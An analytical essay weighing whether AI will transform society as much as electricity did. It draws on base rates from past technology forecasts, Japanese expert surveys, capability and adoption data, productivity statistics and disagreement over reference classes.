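The success rates from the old lists apply to AI only if AI resembles the technologies on those lists. Many critics of the AI industry think it does, while many people in the industry think AI is unprecedented. They disagree partly about which feature matters, because AI could spread as slowly as a typical technology and still eventually change society more than most.

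### The case that AI is typical

AI has a long record of premature promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

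The people who make these promises often gain from them. In Issues in Science and Technology, Funk (2019) described a McKinsey report that extrapolated the claimed successes of two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Nest, to a 10 percent cut in the energy use of whole countries. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is just as suspicious of alarming claims. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk about catastrophe as a misdirection, as if they were passive witnesses to a danger somebody else should prevent.

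A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a claim little weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Funk also counted DeepMind's loss of about $580 million in 2017 as a sign of hype. In 2024, two DeepMind scientists shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, so the loss was a poor guide to what the research would produce.

The more substantial argument is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Both are computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the process into four stages:

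1. AI models become more capable.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as agents that write software.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for.
4. Organizations, jobs and laws change to suit them.

Narayanan says the fourth stage has not really started, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He compares this stage to the redesign of factories around electric motors, which took about 40 years.

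However, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't use the word to mean typical of the technologies on a futurist's list. Narayanan also describes AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Mounk objects that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. He is right by the standard of the 1967 list, since only two to four of its 100 entries had effects that large.

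The argument therefore supports later dates for the changes AI is claimed to bring, but not cutting the probability of an eventual transformation to a few percent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to quantify probabilities, but they describe their scenario as the median outcome.

### AI in Japan's surveys

Japan's national surveys show how expert interest in AI rose and fell. Two NISTEP researchers, 岸本 and 富澤, searched the topics of all twelve surveys for "AI" or its Japanese equivalent (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 2025). They found 122 topics, all in the fourth survey or later.

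| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

AI's share of all topics rose from about 1 percent in 1987 and 1992 to about 5 percent in 2025. 岸本 and 富澤 connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Since the experts settle the topics a few years before publication, the share lags behind the enthusiasm.

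The count reached zero in 2010, two years before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by large margins and twelve years before ChatGPT. The earlier peak preceded a long disappointment. In this series, at least, expert attention to AI was a poor guide to what followed, so today's 44 topics are poor evidence of either success or another bubble.

The search only finds topics that use the term "AI", so it would miss any on speech recognition or machine translation that didn't use it. Some of the fall after 1997 may only show that the term had gone out of fashion.

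Four of the topics that appeared in both 1987 and 1992 can be compared with today's systems. The experts gave the importance scores, and the grades are judgments.

| Topic | Importance, 1987 and 1992 | Closest thing today | Arrived | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation that does a secretary's work | 61, 53 | AI agents that draft letters and arrange meetings | Partly | No |
| Teaching AI with an experienced teacher's knowledge | 51, 46 | Chatbots that explain and answer questions | Yes | Yes |
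| Home AI that checks the health of elderly and disabled people | 57, 55 | Watches that detect falls and irregular heartbeats | Partly | No |
| AI that joins computer chips to living cells | 55, 57 | Neurons grown on chips in laboratories | Partly | No |

The teaching grade is generous, because a chatbot that knows the subject may be worse than a teacher at noticing what a pupil has misunderstood. Chatbots good enough to do a teacher's or a secretary's job appeared only at the end of 2022, 35 years after the 1987 survey and 30 years after the 1992 one. By then the experts' median dates had probably passed. Someone grading in 2020 would have graded both topics as unrealized, or at best partly realized.

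Of the 13 AI topics in 1987, the experts rated robots for work in space most important, at 90, and an AI that advises families at home least important, at 30. In 1992 the experts gave the two lowest importance scores to the teaching AI and a conversational AI that offers hints for new ideas. People now commonly use chatbots for all three low-ranked purposes. The experts foresaw several uses of AI but misjudged which ones people would take up.

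### The case that AI is not typical

AI belongs to computing and communication, the field with the best record on Kahn and Wiener's list. About 80 percent of the entries in that field came true.

A sceptic can reply that AI long lagged behind the rest of that field. Computers became cheaper roughly as forecasters expected, but good machine translation arrived decades late. Applying computing's success rate to AI therefore counts successes in cheap hardware and satellite links as evidence about AI. The rate also measures whether predicted technologies arrived, so it has little bearing on whether an AI system that already works will transform anything.

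Recent forecasts about AI have done better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", although they describe their own framework as radically different from that of *AI 2027*. They add that his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong, and Kokotajlo has accepted this. Wise found the same weakness in forecasts from before 1940.

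One forecaster's success doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed, and people remember this essay because its forecasts did well. Narayanan mentions a famous counterexample, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown.

AI would differ most clearly from other technologies, such as the dynamo, if it could speed up invention itself, including the invention of better AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thinks people might soon build an AI system able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the claim. If he is right, the rate at which past technologies transformed society could be far too low an estimate for AI, because people had to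 make every improvement to those technologies.

Some past technologies helped to improve themselves. For decades, engineers have used computers to design computer chips, so computing's record already includes some of this feedback. The new claim about AI is that the feedback could continue without people.

Narayanan thinks "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for this process, covers very different things. At one extreme, a program tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which automated tools have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas go into AI. He expects faster progress where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and much slower progress in creativity. He presents his explanations for this gap as hypotheses that need testing.

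Kirgis and colleagues tested this distinction in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the attempts and rejected both.

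Using unpublished papers was a good choice because the agents couldn't find the answers online. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders were judging rivals to their own work, and newer models have come out since. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) presents the result as early evidence.

By contrast, Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both results could be correct, because a model can lead much supervised work without being able to answer an open research question.

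Even a large acceleration in research might not speed up everything that depends on it. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of people. Faster drug design would not shorten those trials. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that such limits aren't fixed, and that regulators could ask whether drug testing can be made faster.

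Narayanan and Kapoor write in the main text of their guide that their framework would still hold if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. The footnote's position seems better, because their evidence comes from technologies that never recursively improved themselves.

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. A version of the essay on the LessWrong forum, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal.

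That objection is sound. A technology as important as electricity and one far more important could both spread slowly for their first ten years, so a slow start is weak evidence about which kind AI is. A fast start would be similarly weak evidence for the critics.

### Evidence on arrival

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The length therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher.

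Systems have also improved on unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best score was about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the setup intended for comparing models.

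These results don't show that anyone can leave the systems to work alone. Narayanan distinguishes capability from reliability. An agent that scores 70 percent might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, and so complete three tasks in a row only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

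Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results make the prediction look less likely to hold, though they don't strictly refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests.

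Computers can now converse in ordinary language and complete software tasks lasting hours, so the base rate for whether a heralded technology arrives matters only for claims about what AI can't yet do, such as any office job dependably. For that claim, the rate should be higher than it was before these systems existed, though nobody has counted how often technologies that got this far went on to do what was predicted.

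### Evidence on adoption

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Few products have reached so many people within three years of launch. By the definition used for the old lists, general chatbots are probably already in wide use among individuals.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against using the number of people who have a technology to measure how much they use it. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but people take much longer to change how they work. They point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This suggests that at least part of the obstacle was the product's design,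 which a company can fix quickly.

The same problem affects figures for professions. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Firms are further behind. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, with no change to the question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At half a point a month, the share would reach 50 percent in early 2031, but that date is only a rough guide because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The measure also counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI.

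McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier.

Based on the average rates from the old lists, knowing that a technology has reached wide use raises its estimated chance of causing a transformation on the scale of electricity from 7 to 19 percent. Chatbots have probably reached wide use, while agents that do a whole job have at best arrived.

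### Evidence on transformation

Productivity statistics don't yet show a transformation. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth since the end of 2019 at about 1.8 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. At its peak, information technology alone added 1.5 points a year. Most of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for much of this small improvement.

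McKinsey's survey finds a similar gap inside companies. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent over the year, while the use of agents spread. This is weak evidence against large gains, because the companies estimated the effect themselves. They may also be paying for training and reorganization first, or competition may be passing the gains to customers as lower prices.

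Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Narayanan's account of software work could explain most of the difference. He says writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI makes the coding part 2.8 times as fast (a 180 percent increase) and leaves the rest unchanged, a project takes 79 percent of its former time (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8), so the same people can finish 27 percent more projects. Even instant coding would raise the number of finished projects by only 50 percent.

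The close match with 30 percent is partly luck, since 180 percent is the top of the range and activity isn't the same as speed. The calculation also assumes that AI won't help with the other two thirds. If it starts to, the limit rises. The lack of a rise in downloads is a separate problem, because extra programs that nobody wants add little to the economy.

A productivity gain limited to writing software would barely show up in national statistics. If writing software were 2 percent of the economy and became 30 percent more efficient over three years, it would add about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth. A transformation would require gains in many industries, or new products that the statistics can detect.

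This evidence should lower the probability that AI transforms the economy within the next few years. It should hardly change the probability for the 2080s, because at a comparable stage both electricity and many technologies that later failed had produced little measurable growth. AI's long-run outcome is censored, meaning that it has not yet been observed.

### How forecasters differ

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people predict when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The weaker kind is a single system that can pass as human in a text conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger kind must also pass as human in a longer, more hostile conversation and assemble a model car.

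The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, when most of its expert panel would agree that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's forecast, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), is about AI that builds its successor with no human involvement.

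| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

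The experts' date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, and their median probability that it does is 80 percent. Someone who held both views would give it a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50 percent only some years later. However, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

None of these is a forecast that AI will transform society. Clark and Narayanan could both be right about dates if an AI built its successor in 2028 and the economy then took twenty years to adapt. They disagree about whether such an AI would greatly speed up that adaptation. Some newer topics in the Japanese surveys do concern transformative effects. One in the 2025 survey is about AI creating work and halving working hours, and the experts gave it an importance score of 86.

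### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

Any technology belongs to many classes, and the share of technologies that transformed society differs from class to class. The logician John Venn described this problem in 1866. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis." One person says AI is like the other entries on a futurist's list, another replies that it is like electricity, and neither has a reason that would persuade the other.

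| Class AI might belong to | Share that transformed society | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries on the 1967 list | 2–4% | Most are much narrower than AI |
| Whole fields on the 1967 list | 11% or 22% | Only nine cases |
| Entries on that list in wide use | About 19% | An estimate, from about 16 cases |
| General-purpose technologies | Nearly all | They are in the class because they succeeded |

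The last class can't be used to estimate the probability that AI will transform society, because historians put a technology in it after seeing its effects. Placing AI there assumes the answer. Comparing AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions has the same problem. Such a class can still be used to estimate how long a transformation takes when one happens, which is how Narayanan uses electricity.

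A better approach is to choose features that forecasters could see at the time and that separated past successes from failures. The tallies give some support to two such features. Information technologies did better than physical ones, and technologies that had already been demonstrated arrived more often than those that existed only as ideas. A technology's ability to improve itself might matter more than either, but the old lists contain too few examples to test this.

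It also helps to write the rule down before looking up the rates, and then to apply it to other technologies. Someone who gives AI a high probability because it is a form of computing should do the same for blockchain. If AI is discounted because its promoters stand to gain, the same discount should apply to railways, whose promoters also stood to gain.

People who can't agree on one class can take a weighted average of several. For example, equal weights on single entries, at 3 percent, and whole fields, at 22 percent, give a combined estimate of 12.5 percent. Moving ten points of weight from one class to the other changes the estimate by only about two points, so the exact weights may not be worth a long argument.

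Events can then change the weights. Suppose the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that half of American firms will use AI by 2030 if AI behaves like a whole field, but only a 20 percent chance if it behaves like a single entry. If they do, the odds in favor of the whole-field class triple, its weight rises to 75 percent, and the estimate rises to about 17 percent. If they don't, the weight falls to a third and the estimate to about 9 percent. These probabilities are invented, but writing down real ones in advance would make it harder for either side to change classes after seeing the result.
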